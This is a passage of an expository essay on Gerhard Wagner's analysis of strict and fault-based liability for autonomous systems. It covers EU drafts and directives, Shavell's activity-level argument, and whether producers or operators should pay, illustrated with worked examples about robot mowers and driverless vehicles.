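# Gerhard Wagner on strict and fault-based liability for AI

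## Wagner's work, the liability rules he compares and the goal he sets

Liability law is the part of private law that determines when one person must pay for harm to another. It developed to deal with careless people and with machines that do what their makers designed them to do. Software that selects its own actions fits neither case well. When a self-driving car or a robot mower hurts somebody, the person who switched it on may have done nothing wrong, and the company that programmed it may not have foreseen what it would do. Since about 2017, European lawyers and legislators have argued over who should pay for such accidents and whether that party should pay only when at fault.

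Gerhard Wagner has taken part in that argument from the start. He holds the chair for private law, business law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin and co-edits the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a leading German journal of private law. He has a master's degree in law from the University of Chicago, where much of the economic analysis of law began. He judges a liability rule by how people will behave once it is in force. In EU debates he has criticised the European Parliament's idea of making robots legal persons and commented on successive drafts of new liability rules. He also gave evidence to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, in April 2026. His subject throughout is what he calls autonomous systems, which are machines or programs whose code does not fix their behaviour in advance with "if this, then that" commands. He considers it irrelevant to liability law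 whether such a system counts as artificial intelligence.

His main papers on the subject, with the question behind each:

- Wagner's *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* ("Product liability for autonomous systems", December 2017, reissued as a working paper in 2019): does existing product liability law work for self-driving cars and similar machines, or does it need replacing?
- Wagner's *Robot Liability*, a talk of 2018 that went into a collected volume of 2019: which rules give the makers and users of robots the right incentives?
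- Wagner's *Robot, Inc.* (2019): should an autonomous system be a legal person that can itself owe damages?
- An article of 2020 on responsibility and digital technology, in the journal *Versicherungsrecht*: who should answer for harm as control passes from users to producers?
- A paper of 2021 on the European Parliament's draft liability regulation: is it right to place strict liability on those who operate AI systems?
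- Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2021), a conference paper: should two parties answer for the same self-driving car?
- Wagner's *Digitale Ordnungspolitik* (2022), from a lecture of 2020: what place does liability have in a market economy that the state frames but does not steer?
- "Liability Rules for the Digital Age" (2022): do the European Commission's proposals of that year put liability in the right place?
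- Wagner's statement to the Bundestag (2026), on the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*: does the German bill carry the EU's new Product Liability Directive of 2024 properly into national law?

### One accident under three rules

Suppose a robot mower, with nobody steering it, leaves its lawn through a gap in the hedge and cuts a sleeping neighbour's foot. The neighbour might seek compensation from the operator, here meaning whoever owns, keeps or uses the machine after its sale, or from the producer, meaning whoever designed, programmed or made it.

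Under fault-based liability, called negligence in common-law systems, she must prove that the party she sues failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The standard is objective. It depends on what a careful person in that position would have done, so a defendant's own clumsiness or ignorance is no excuse. She wins against the operator if it knew about the gap and ignored a warning in the manual, but loses if it followed the manual exactly. She can also sue the producer under this rule. German courts have made this easier since a 1968 case about contaminated chicken vaccine by requiring the producer to show that it was not careless once the claimant proves that the product left the factory defective.

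Under strict liability, she has to prove much less. If she shows that the mower injured her, the party named in the rule must pay, however careful that party was. Germany has no such rule for mowers, but it has one for cars. Wagner explains that the victim of a road accident has to show only that a car in operation caused the harm, and the operator escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, such as a natural disaster. The same rule applies when a computer is driving.

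Product liability is a claim against the producer for harm that a defective product causes. In the EU it rests on the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which the 2024 directive replaces. The neighbour has to prove her injury, a defect in the mower and the causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and under the 1985 directive the relevant time is when the product went on the market.

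Textbooks traditionally classify this last rule as strict liability. Wagner thinks the label is misleading, and much of his later argument depends on this point. His 2017 article distinguishes design, instruction and manufacturing defects. A mower has a design defect if the producer should have used a better design, and an instruction defect if the manual left out a warning that the user needed. In both cases, he argues, calling the product defective means that the producer did not take the care it owed. German courts apply the same standard to these defects under either regime. Liability goes beyond this duty of care only for manufacturing defects. If one mower in a hundred thousand leaves the line with a loose blade guard, the producer is liable even though no inspection could have caught it. Wagner considers even this difference very small, if it exists at all.

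A neighbour injured by a correctly assembled mower is not much better off under product liability than under fault-based liability. The mower did what its software led it to do, so she must show that the software should have been safer, which Wagner concedes is difficult for an outsider. The 2024 directive expressly covers software and gives claimants access to evidence. EU states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it.

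### What the law should minimise

In part IV of *Robot Liability*, Wagner adopts the usual law and economics standard for choosing among these rules. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total cost of accidents, which consists of victims' losses, the cost of precautions, the cost of bearing risk, and the cost of running the legal system.

The scheme goes back to Guido Calabresi, the American scholar and judge whose book *The Costs of Accidents* appeared in 1970. Calabresi grouped the items into three layers. Primary costs are the harm itself together with what people spend to prevent it. An invented example shows why the two are counted together. Suppose one mower in 1,000 injures somebody during its working life and the average injury costs €30,000, so that expected harm is €30 per mower. A €20 sensor cuts the rate to one in 5,000 and expected harm to €6. The total falls from €30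 to €26, so the producer should fit the sensor. A second €20 sensor would remove the last €6 of harm but raise the total to €40. On this standard the producer should leave it out, even though one mower in 5,000 will still injure somebody. Wagner openly accepts this consequence, because the aim is to prevent only harm that no greater benefit outweighs.

Secondary costs arise from how a loss is distributed. A bill for €30,000 may ruin one neighbour who cannot work for a year, while 5,000 mower buyers who pay €6 each will hardly notice it. Insurance, or a slightly higher price for every mower, lowers secondary costs by spreading the loss, without preventing any accidents.

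Tertiary costs are the costs of lawyers, experts, courts and claims departments. In the 2017 article, Wagner describes how German insurers have long limited them. When an insurer has paid a victim and could claim the money back from another party (recourse), the two sides' insurers often settle such claims at a flat rate under a sharing agreement instead of disputing each case.

The layers conflict. Cover that spreads every loss evenly weakens the producer's reason to buy the first sensor, while a detailed inquiry into each accident strengthens that reason but adds fees. Wagner gives most weight to the primary layer. He wants whoever causes harm to bear its cost (cost internalisation), so that prices reflect it and the party able to prevent the harm has a reason to do so.

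### Why compensation does not settle who pays

Wagner argues that the aim of compensating victims, which most people would call the purpose of liability, gives legislators no basis for deciding whom to hold liable. He does not dispute that victims should be compensated, but insurers can compensate them just as well, and often more cheaply than a lawsuit would.

Wagner uses the self-driving car as his example. An injured pedestrian in Germany will claim against the car's operator because that claim requires so little proof. Compulsory insurance covers the operator's liability, and a compensation fund covers accidents involving uninsured cars or drivers who flee, so the pedestrian gets paid before anyone considers the producer's liability. Wagner adds that motorists ultimately bear the cost either way, through their insurance premiums if the operator is liable or through the price of the car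 if the producer is. He therefore chooses between the two solely by whether holding the operator or the producer liable will do more to prevent accidents.

A critic who puts compensation first can answer that Wagner has picked the easy case. Nobody has to insure a robot mower. If one injures a neighbour, her health insurance will pay for surgery but not for her pain, and perhaps not for all her lost earnings. She bears the rest herself unless she can prove fault or a defect. A legislature could address this gap with a duty to insure or a fund, and could attach either to the operator or to the producer, so Wagner's point about who should pay still holds. His point about how strict their liability should be is weaker. Where no insurance fills the gap, the choice between fault and strict liability decides whether some victims receive anything, and a cost-minimiser has to count leaving them uncompensated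 as a secondary cost.

The objection from fairness is more fundamental, because it is an objection to the sum itself. According to corrective justice, a view whose best-known modern defender in tort law is Ernest Weinrib, liability repairs a wrong between two particular people. The neighbour has a claim on whoever wronged her, even if paying her deters nobody. A related idea, common in German law, is that whoever profits from a risk should bear the losses it causes. In the 2017 article, Wagner responds to a version of this idea from a lawyer named Lutz, who had argued in 2015 that car producers should not take over accident costs from operators, since operators control the car's danger for their own benefit. Wagner replies that operators pay in either case, and that the accidents at issue are by definition caused by a defect in the car.

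Wagner concedes that including accident costs in the purchase price is unfair in one way, because people who drive little subsidise people who drive a lot. He calls this regrettable and points out that car insurance already does much the same, since premiums track mileage only roughly. This will not persuade a convinced follower of Weinrib, who cares that the right person pays and not merely that the sums balance. But corrective justice gives little guidance on the mower. Its operator and its producer both helped put it beside the deckchair, and if neither was careless, it is unclear that either has wronged anyone.

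### Why new technology should get no discount

Wagner also rejects using liability law to promote innovation. When the European Commission began work on the subject, it wanted rules that would protect users and also ease the introduction of new technology. Wagner questions the two assumptions he sees behind this, that strict rules hold innovation back and that this is bad.

Wagner starts with history. Prussia passed a strict liability law for railways in 1838, within two years of its first train. Germany adopted a similar rule for genetic engineering in 1990. In both cases lawmakers imposed harsher liability on a new technology than people ordinarily face. Prussia's railways still spread, although nobody can know how fast they would have spread under a milder rule.

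Wagner then distinguishes liability from regulation, which can stifle a harmless technology if the regulator acts on a false alarm. Liability does not carry this risk because it applies only after harm has occurred, and in Germany mostly only to bodily injury and property damage. A society can therefore allow a technology into use and find out how dangerous it is, while the people it injures can claim compensation.

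Wagner acknowledges that liability makes harmful activities more expensive, and he likens it to a "tax" on technologies that increase harm. A producer who must pay for all the harm it causes will expand production only until the benefit of one more unit equals the combined cost of making it, precautions and expected harm. A mower might be worth €550 to its buyer, cost €500 to make, including precautions, and do €80 of expected harm. If neither the producer nor the buyer pays for the harm, both can gain from the sale, but society as a whole is €30 worse off. Relief from liability would keep that mower on the market and leave the neighbours to bear the harm. Wagner therefore sees such relief as a subsidy for dangerous activity. Safer technologies benefit from full liability because they have less harm to pay for, and he expects many digital systems to be safer. He cites official figures that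 human error plays a part in 94 per cent of American road accidents and that driver misconduct causes about 66 per cent of German accidents with injuries. These figures are an upper limit on the safety gain because they leave out any new errors that a program might make.

A better argument for relief than the cost of liability is that innovation usually has other effects on third parties, and Wagner himself notes that his result holds only where there are none. Early mowers may yield data that make later ones safer, including those of competitors. The first producer collects none of that benefit while paying for all of the harm, so it will build too few. Wagner objects to relief partly on principle. He writes in the ordoliberal tradition, a German school of thought which holds that the state should set general rules for markets and not favour particular industries, and he counts a liability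 discount as such a favour. He also argues from incentives. In the 2017 article he grants that a producer with immunity would still take some care, since unsafe cars sell badly. But he does not think reputation is enough, particularly as courts would no longer investigate the accidents. He considers it absurd to grant immunity to new technology in particular, because its dangers are the hardest for lawmakers to foresee. One could add that public research money would reward the early producer just as well, without leaving the people its mowers injure to bear the cost.

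Wagner goes too far in saying that no class of product enjoys such immunity. That may be true in Europe, but in the United States, Congress has shielded vaccine makers from most injury claims since the 1980s. A fund financed by a tax on each dose compensates the injured. Congress did this to keep producers in the market, so at least one legislature has found the innovation argument persuasive.

The claim that full liability favours safer machines holds only if people who use the older technology must also pay for the harm it causes. This is true on German roads, where the operator of an ordinary car is already strictly liable. But a person who injures a neighbour with a hand-pushed mower pays only if careless. A strict rule for robot mowers alone would therefore add the cost of accidents that happen without carelessness to robot mowers but not to hand-pushed ones, which could slow the switch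 to robots even where they are safer.

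## When strict liability does better than fault

A strictly liable operator pays even for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented. This burden can discourage people from using new machines, but it is also the main economic reason for strict liability. Wagner takes this argument from a 1980 article by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

### Care levels and activity levels

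Shavell separates two decisions that affect how many accidents happen. The care level is how much a party spends on precautions each time it acts, and the activity level is how often it acts.

In theory, a firm takes the same care under strict and fault-based liability if courts require exactly the cost-effective precautions. A strictly liable firm pays for its precautions and for the harm that still occurs, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A firm under fault-based liability takes the precautions that courts require, because complying is cheaper than paying for the accidents. If courts misjudge the standard, fault-based liability produces too much care or too little, as Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) point out in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*. The care a strictly liable firm takes does not depend on courts knowing which precautions are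 cost-effective.

Under fault-based liability, a firm that has taken due care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it ignores that harm when it decides how often to act (its activity level).

Suppose, in an example that is not Wagner's, that a firm sends delivery robots along pavements. Each trip costs 4 to run. Taking care costs another 2 and cuts the expected harm to pedestrians from 8 to 3, so it is well worthwhile. Successive trips are worth 12, 10, 8, 7 and 5. Under fault-based liability, the careful firm pays 6 a trip and makes every trip worth more than that. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining expected harm of 3, which brings its cost to 9 a trip.

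| | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm per trip | 6 | 9 |
| Trips made | 4 | 2 |
| Firm's gain | 13 | 4 |
| Harm that pedestrians bear | 12 | 0 |
| Net social gain | 1 | 4 |

The difference comes from the third and fourth trips, which are worth 8 and 7 but each cost 9 including the harm to pedestrians. Suppose instead that the same care cuts the harm to 0.1 rather than 3. The strictly liable firm then bears a cost of 6.1 per trip and makes four trips, the same number as under fault-based liability.

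Let *x* be the cost of a trip with due care and *h* the expected harm that remains. Under fault-based liability, the firm adds trips until the last one is worth only *x*. Under strict liability, it stops when the last one is worth *x* + *h*. Since *x* + *h* is the full cost to society, the firm runs the right number of trips only under strict liability. How much this matters depends on *h*.

Insurance can undo the effect. If an insurer charged the strictly liable firm a flat premium of 12, one more trip would again cost only 6. The firm would make four trips and still keep a profit of 1. To prevent this, the premium has to rise with the number of trips. That should be easier for robots that log each trip than for ordinary cars.

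Strict liability also gives victims less reason to look after themselves, because they expect full compensation. Legislators can counter this by reducing the claims of careless victims, but they have no similar way to limit how often victims expose themselves to a risk. This hardly matters for pedestrians, because nobody wants them to give up walking. It matters more where both sides create the same risk. A cyclist who rides twice as much will be in about twice as many collisions, and under fault-based liability he bears his own injuries whenever the other rider was careful. Under strict liability he would instead pay for the other rider's injuries, which would be about as large on average, so little would change except the number of claims.

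### Wagner's test and the Parliament's draft

Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, derives a test from this reasoning. Strict liability suits activities that carry a significant risk even after people have taken all cost-effective precautions, while fault-based liability suits ordinary risks that people impose on one another. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, similarly reserves strict liability for activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use.

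The test concerns only the danger that remains after precautions. In both versions of the delivery example, the robot causes expected harm of 8 if the firm is careless. Strict liability is a candidate only in the version where the robot still causes harm of 3 when the firm is careful.

Wagner was commenting on *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution in which the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a complete draft. Under the draft, operators of "high-risk" AI systems would be strictly liable, except in cases of force majeure, and would have to carry insurance. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable for fault, but courts would presume fault. To avoid liability, an operator would normally have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed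 the updates. "Operator" covered both the party using the system and, in some cases, a company running it in the background. Herbert Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, noted that this left the responsibility of manufacturers unclear.

Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Severity, likelihood, context and the system's degree of autonomy would all count. By "random" it meant mainly that the victims are strangers, such as people on a public square, rather than patients who have agreed to an operation. This fits Shavell's argument, because strangers, unlike customers, cannot respond to a risk by refusing the service or demanding a lower price. But the definition omits how much of the risk careful operators could remove, which is the central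 question in Wagner's test.

Parliament voted for strict liability for high-risk systems but left blank the annex that was supposed to list them all.

Wagner still thinks a list is the right method, if the legislature writes it. The alternative is a general clause under which courts decide case by case whether an activity was dangerous enough for strict liability. With a list, operators know before any accident which rule applies and can insure accordingly. Parliament's proposal partly weakened this advantage, because the Commission was to review the list at least every six months and could amend it. The resolution also called for strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission listed such a system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. The draft's articles contain no such rule, and retroactive liability would be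 hard to insure against.

Wagner also argues that the lower tier's fault-based rule would force some EU states to give up more generous laws. In France, for example, people are liable without fault for harm done by things in their keeping. The draft's preamble preserves stricter national laws for unlisted systems, but the article that sets out the rule does not repeat this, and a preamble does not bind courts as an article does. Wagner's worry is reasonable, although adding a sentence to the article would have resolved it.

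He also disputes that autonomy belongs in the definition. In his view, a machine does not become more dangerous merely because software controls it. A mower is dangerous because of its blades, and a car because of its weight and speed. A drone can fall on somebody whether a person or a program is flying it. If the program is the better driver, as Wagner expects for cars, autonomy reduces the risk. Buiten and colleagues agree that AI systems are not inherently riskier and expect them to be generally safer than what they replace. German law already takes this approach, with strict liability for cars and aircraft, including drones, but not for mowers.

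### Limits on compensation

Wagner also criticises the draft's low liability caps. The operator of a high-risk system would pay at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, whereas German road traffic law caps liability for injuries caused by automated driving at €10 million.

Parliament explained the low caps by saying that they apply to the harm to one person from one operation of a system, whereas the product liability cap can cover a whole series of defective products. Article 5 of its own draft contradicts this, because everyone injured in the same operation shares a single cap and their payments are reduced in proportion. If a driverless minibus injured ten people with losses of €500,000 each, the operator would pay €2 million of the €5 million loss, or €200,000 per person.

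A low cap therefore brings back the problem that strict liability was supposed to solve. The minibus operator can ignore 60 per cent of the harm when it decides how many buses to run. The cap limits compensation only in severe accidents, which are the main reason for treating a machine as high-risk. The draft preserves additional claims under contract and product liability law but does not mention claims for ordinary negligence, so it is uncertain whether the passengers could recover the rest of their losses by proving fault.

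In *Liability for AI*, Zech (2021) defends liability caps because they make the risk calculable and therefore insurable. This argument supports a cap close to the most that insurers are willing to cover, and the German figure suggests that they will cover far more than €2 million.

### Whether unpredictability is a risk of its own

Applying Wagner's test requires knowing roughly how much harm remains after due care, and perhaps nobody knows this for a new kind of machine. Zech bases his argument for strict liability on this ignorance. Under fault-based liability, courts decide which precautions are necessary, although they know less about the technology than its developers. Victims of dangers that science could not yet have discovered also get nothing, because nobody can have a duty to avoid such dangers. A strictly liable company has to estimate the danger itself, and it pays if the estimate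 is too low. Zech cites a 1999 article by Wagner for the idea that strict liability puts private knowledge of risks to use in this way. He does not extend the argument to consumers, who have no such knowledge.

Zech adds that strict liability gives firms a reason to look for safer technology. Suppose a newly invented sensor cuts the remaining harm in the delivery example from 3 a trip to 1. A strictly liable firm saves 2 on every trip, less the price of the sensor. A careful firm under fault-based liability saves nothing, because it was not paying for that harm. It may even prefer that nobody invent the sensor, because once it exists, courts might require firms to use it.

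These arguments would extend strict liability to machines that Wagner's test leaves out, including some that turn out to be fairly harmless. They are convincing only for machines that can do serious damage. A light robot mower moving at walking pace may do something its programmers never imagined, but its size and speed limit the harm. The same uncertainty about a driverless lorry's software is much more serious. Legislators can judge weight, speed and access to public places before they have any accident statistics, and could use these criteria to list the machines subject to strict liability until they know more. Germany's strict liability law for genetic engineering, which Wagner cites as a precedent, was passed when the dangers of that technology were largely unknown.

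Buiten and colleagues add a distinction that Wagner's claim about autonomy does not capture. If robots fail independently, no pedestrian can foresee the next accident, but a firm with thousands of robots can predict the yearly total quite well. That kind of unpredictability does not undermine the liability rules. Software can also fail in many machines at once, because they all run the same version. Such failures may be rare, leaving little experience from which to judge whether the firm was careful.

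Buiten and colleagues give the example of an event that would do €1 million of harm. With proper care its probability is 1 per cent, but the firm has let it rise to 5 per cent. In theory, a court applying fault-based liability could charge the firm only for the excess risk, which is four fifths of the harm, or €800,000. Strict liability would charge the full €1 million. Both rules give the firm the same incentive to be careful, because each additional percentage point of risk adds €10,000 to its expected damages. But under fault-based liability, the court has to estimate both probabilities after seeing a single event. They therefore prefer strict liability where failures are rare and affect many people at once.

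The same figures illustrate Shavell's point about activity. A firm that keeps the probability of harm at 1 per cent can expect to pay nothing under fault-based liability and €10,000 under strict liability, which is the expected harm that remains after due care. Even if autonomy does not raise the average level of risk, as Wagner argues, it may still strengthen the case for strict liability by making fault harder to judge.

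### Whether courts could control activity through fault

Courts might make fault-based liability account for the activity level by treating too much activity as negligence. In the delivery example, a court would have to find the firm negligent for making the third and fourth trips. The court could count the trips from the robot's log, but it would also need to know that those trips were worth only 8 and 7, and the firm has every reason to overstate their value.

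Courts can deal with cruder questions than how often someone should use a system. Buiten and colleagues consider the owner of a vacuum robot negligent if he lets it run unwatched among small children. They are less sure that merely putting an autonomous system into operation can count as negligent in every EU state. Parliament's draft would have helped a little, because it required operators to choose a suitable system for the task, but none of its duties concerned how often they used the system.

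Courts could also demand so much care that fault-based liability becomes strict in practice. Zech objects that this decision belongs to the legislature, and that companies would not know what to expect until enough cases had come to court. He also warns of hindsight bias, since judges who know that an accident happened are likely to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Fault-based liability can therefore influence where and for what purpose people use a machine, but it has little effect on how much they use it.

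### When strict liability goes too far

Strict liability can also reduce an activity too much if other people share in its benefits, as Buiten and colleagues stress. Suppose each robot trip in the example takes a van off the road and so spares other people harm of 3. This cancels out the harm the robot does, so all four trips become worthwhile. Fault-based liability is then the better rule, because the four trips made under it produce a social gain of 13, while the two trips that a strictly liable firm would make produce only 10.

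As with robot and hand-pushed mowers, much depends on whether people who use the older technology already pay for the harm it causes, as van operators do in Germany. Wagner's test has no step for checking this, so a legislature that used it would also have to look at what the new machine replaces.

Buiten and colleagues would allow strict liability only in particular sectors or applications, preferably where EU safety rules already exist. They advise against a general list of high-risk AI because the same system can be dangerous in one place and harmless in another, and may change after it is sold, so the list would need constant revision. They also doubt that the list would contain much, because cars and medical devices have their own rules and most other AI systems are not dangerous enough. The blank annex supports this doubt. In practice they differ little from Wagner, since a legislature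 that regulates sector by sector also decides in advance which machines fall under strict liability.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, nevertheless returns to the idea of a general regime. It again recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, but now with a single responsible operator. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study uses the definition of high risk in the EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems before they cause harm.

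The AI Act's definition of high-risk systems fits Wagner's test badly. It includes, for instance, software that ranks job applicants. If the software works properly and ranks someone second, that person loses the job to another applicant, whose gain largely offsets the loss. Shavell's argument therefore gives no reason to make employers use the software less. The 2020 draft had the same flaw, because its strict liability covered some immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. If the software is biased, that is a fault in the software or its use, and a claimant can challenge it under discrimination law without strict liability.

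## Who should pay: the producer or the operator

After a legislature lists the machines subject to strict liability, it must decide who will be liable. The European Parliament chose operators. Wagner thinks it chose wrongly, because software has changed who controls the machine.

### How software moves control to the producer

In an ordinary car, the driver decides how fast to go, how much distance to keep and when to overtake. The producer can supply working brakes and a body that absorbs a crash, but it cannot stop the driver from speeding through a village. A rule that makes careless driving expensive therefore affects the people who can drive more carefully. In a self-driving car, the person in the front seat only enters a destination. The software sets the speed and distance, and that person has no influence on an emergency stop.

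Wagner also points out that every car in the fleet runs the same software. If the program is bad at recognising cyclists at dusk, every car of that model has the problem, and the producer can correct it in all of them with one update. The owners have no access to the program, so the threat of damages cannot make them correct it.

Wagner concludes that liability should fall on the party in control, because a duty to pay prevents accidents only if whoever bears it can do something about them. Calabresi called the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". In a closed product, the producer sells hardware and safety software together and locks the user out of both. Wagner writes that the producer is then clearly the cheapest cost avoider and may be the only party with any practical ability to avoid the accident.

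The cheapest cost avoider has to be identified separately for each precaution, as the robot mower shows. Suppose one garden in fifty has a gap in its hedge, and closing a gap costs €30. That averages €0.60 per mower, while a sensor that keeps the mower on its lawn costs €20 per mower. For this risk, the owner is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the program misclassifies a foot as a tuft of grass, the owner could prevent the injury only by watching the mower whenever it runs, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

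Wagner allows for both cases by keeping operators liable for their own fault. In *Wer trägt die Verantwortung?* ("Who bears responsibility?"), a lecture on care robots for the German Ethics Council, Wagner (2019) says that a care provider must test a robot extensively before using it, explain it in detail to the people in its care, and then maintain and monitor it. These duties are heavier if the robot is a medical device.

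The choice between producer and operator liability probably matters most when buyers cannot judge how safe a machine is. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will arrive at the efficient precautions whichever of them is liable. If operators had to pay for accidents, they would offer less for dangerous machines, and producers would make safer ones to keep their sales. This is plausible for a haulage company that buys 500 lorries and studies the accident data, but much less so for a family choosing between two cars whose driving programs it cannot compare. The choice also matters much less where one company fills both roles, as Waymo does by developing driving software and running its own robotaxi service.

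Human operators partly control many machines, including the robots discussed in *Liability for robots I* (2021). For these robots, Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a rule called "manufacturer residual liability" in *Liability for robots II* (2021). Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the producer pays for the rest. The producer therefore profits from any research that makes its robots safer. Guerra and colleagues expect the cost to reach operators through the price and to discourage excessive use. The price is more likely to discourage excessive use of a robot leased by the hour than of one sold outright, because a purchase price does not rise with use. Wagner divides liability in a similar way, but he would make the producer pay only for harm caused by defects.

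### When users can change the product

Wagner's argument weakens when products are unbundled, that is, when users assemble them from several sources or can alter the software. In his lecture, he imagines somebody who buys a "smart" robot, downloads a care program from the internet and installs it. If the robot then drops a patient, it is hard to say who was in control. Under German law, the robot's producer is responsible for the programs it built in, but it did not choose this one. The program's developer may never have tried it on this robot. The user chose the combination but could not judge whether it was safe. The robot and the program may each work well with other products and fail only when used together.

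The patient may not know whom to sue. The evidence might show a 40 per cent probability that the program caused the injury, 35 per cent that the robot's hardware did and 25 per cent that the user's settings did. A court that requires each claim to be more likely true than not would then dismiss all three, although one of the three parties certainly caused the injury. German courts require even stronger proof. Wagner considers it unacceptable to leave the victim to work out which component caused the harm.

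An expert group convened by the European Commission proposed a partial remedy in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). When several firms cooperate to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit", the victim would have to prove only that some part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, and all the firms would then be jointly liable. This would help when a robot maker and a software company work together, but not when the user has combined products from companies that did not work together.

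In 2018, Wagner advised policymakers to focus on product liability until unbundling became common. This advice still seems sensible for cars, because safety approval gives producers a strong reason to keep driving software closed. It may become outdated sooner for general-purpose robots, which are more useful if their owners can add programs.

### Why car keepers remain strictly liable

Wagner would keep the owners of self-driving cars strictly liable, even though it would seem natural to relieve them if liability should follow control. German road traffic law places strict liability on a car's operator, called its "keeper" (*Halter*), meaning the person who runs it at his or her own expense and usually its owner. Wagner favors this rule because it makes the victim's claim so simple.

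The injured pedestrian still claims from the keeper's insurer, which then seeks reimbursement from the producer if a defect caused the accident. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer likewise pays first and then claims from whoever was responsible.

The insurer is also better placed to sue. An expert analysis of the driving software might cost €50,000, too much to spend on a €40,000 claim. An insurer handling claims from 25 accidents involving the same software could use one analysis for all of them, at €2,000 per claim.

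The arrangement gives the producer a reason to prevent accidents only if insurers can take recourse against it. Suppose a software flaw in a producer's 100,000 cars causes 100 accidents a year at €40,000 each, or €4 million in total, and correcting it costs €2.5 million. With full recourse, the producer corrects the flaw and is €1.5 million better off within a year. If the legislature barred recourse, insurers would pay the €4 million and add €40 to each car's annual premium, and the producer would recover none of the €2.5 million through lower damages. Wagner therefore opposes leaving the cost with keepers, because the producer is the only party able to reduce it and would no longer bear it.

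Partial recourse may not be enough to make the producer correct a flaw. If insurers settled at a flat rate and the producer's side paid half of each claim, correcting the flaw would save the producer €2 million, which is less than the correction costs.

Insurance premiums could restore some of the producer's incentive to make safer cars. German motor insurers already charge more for models with bad claims records, and a buyer who expects to pay an extra €40 a year for ten years should offer up to €400 less for the car. But not many buyers will do this calculation, and a producer that has stopped selling a model loses nothing when premiums for that model rise, whereas recourse makes it pay for accidents caused by the cars it has already sold.

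*Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles*, a case study of the German rules, treats protecting victims and dividing costs as separate questions. Most scholars find the existing framework adequate for protecting victims. On dividing costs, the paper cites the legal scholar Melinda Lohmann, who concluded that insurers' claims against producers would balance the costs fairly. Her conclusion depends on insurers being able to prove defects at a tolerable cost.

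Wagner's support for this arrangement is surprising, because in 2018 he called a very similar one wasteful. He wrote that strict liability for users would shift accident costs away from producers, and that correcting this through recourse would add administrative costs. But he was writing about autonomous systems in general, most of which have no compulsory insurance. Motor insurers and their claims departments already exist, and they will be needed as long as people still drive. For mowers or care robots, a legislature would have to create a compulsory insurance system mainly to pass accident costs on to the producer.

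### Frontend and backend operators

Parliament's draft regulation took its distinction between two kinds of operator from the expert group's 2019 report. Parliament's legal affairs committee drew on concepts developed by Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, according to the university's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020).

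A frontend operator decides on a system's use and benefits from it, as a town does when it runs driverless minibuses. A backend operator continuously shapes the system's features and provides essential support, for example by sending updates and map data. The expert group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk. Parliament instead made them jointly liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from either.

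Wagner objected in 2021 that the draft focused on operators even though producers control the safety of AI systems. He added that the concept of a backend operator created needless friction with the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The company that continuously shapes a system's features is usually its producer, which was already liable under the directive.

Parliament noticed the overlap and included rules on which law takes priority, but those rules lead to odd results. If the town buys its minibuses from a producer that also sends the updates, the town is strictly liable, while the producer is liable only for a defect. If the producer runs the minibuses itself, it is strictly liable for the same software. If a separate company sends the updates, that company is strictly liable unless it counts as a producer, even if it had far less influence on the software than the producer.

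It was unclear whether such a company counted as a producer under the 1985 directive, which covers movable things and electricity. Wagner had observed in *Robot, Inc.* that digital devices blur the distinction between goods and services. The 2024 directive removes much of the uncertainty because it covers software. It also makes producers liable for updates under their control, which leaves little need for a separate category of backend operators. The Commission had already dropped Parliament's approach in 2022 and proposed rules centred on the producer. The European Parliament's 2025 study recommends a single responsible operator, which at least gives up the division into frontend and backend.

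The expert group had better arguments for holding the frontend operator liable. Whoever runs a machine chooses when and where it runs, and therefore whom it endangers. The town can keep its minibuses away from a school at closing time and take them off the road when it snows. It also benefits from the service, and victims can identify it more easily than they can a software company abroad. The town also decides how many journeys the minibuses make, and fault-based liability hardly influences that decision.

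The group admitted that "control" can mean anything from switching a machine on to setting each of its tasks. It also accepted that the more autonomous a system is, the more its risk may depend on the company that updates its algorithms rather than the person who starts it. For private owners of closed products, this comes close to Wagner's own view.

Wagner and the expert group still disagree about businesses and public bodies that run dangerous machines. Under producer liability, a producer that sells a town a minibus outright includes the expected cost of accidents in the price, so each additional journey adds nothing to what the town pays for accidents. Producer liability would affect the number of journeys only if the producer charged by the journey or the kilometre. The expert group therefore has the better case here for operator liability, as long as the operator can seek recourse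 against the producer when a defect caused the accident. Wagner accepts this combination for cars, and a minibus that is dangerous because of its weight and speed is hard to distinguish from a car.

### Whose fault should count

Where no rule makes the keeper of an autonomous system strictly liable, Wagner wants operators to pay only when they are at fault. In 2018 he called this fully adequate for closed products. But he also describes an operator's own fault as an inadequate trigger for liability when an autonomous system causes the harm, which seems to contradict his first position.

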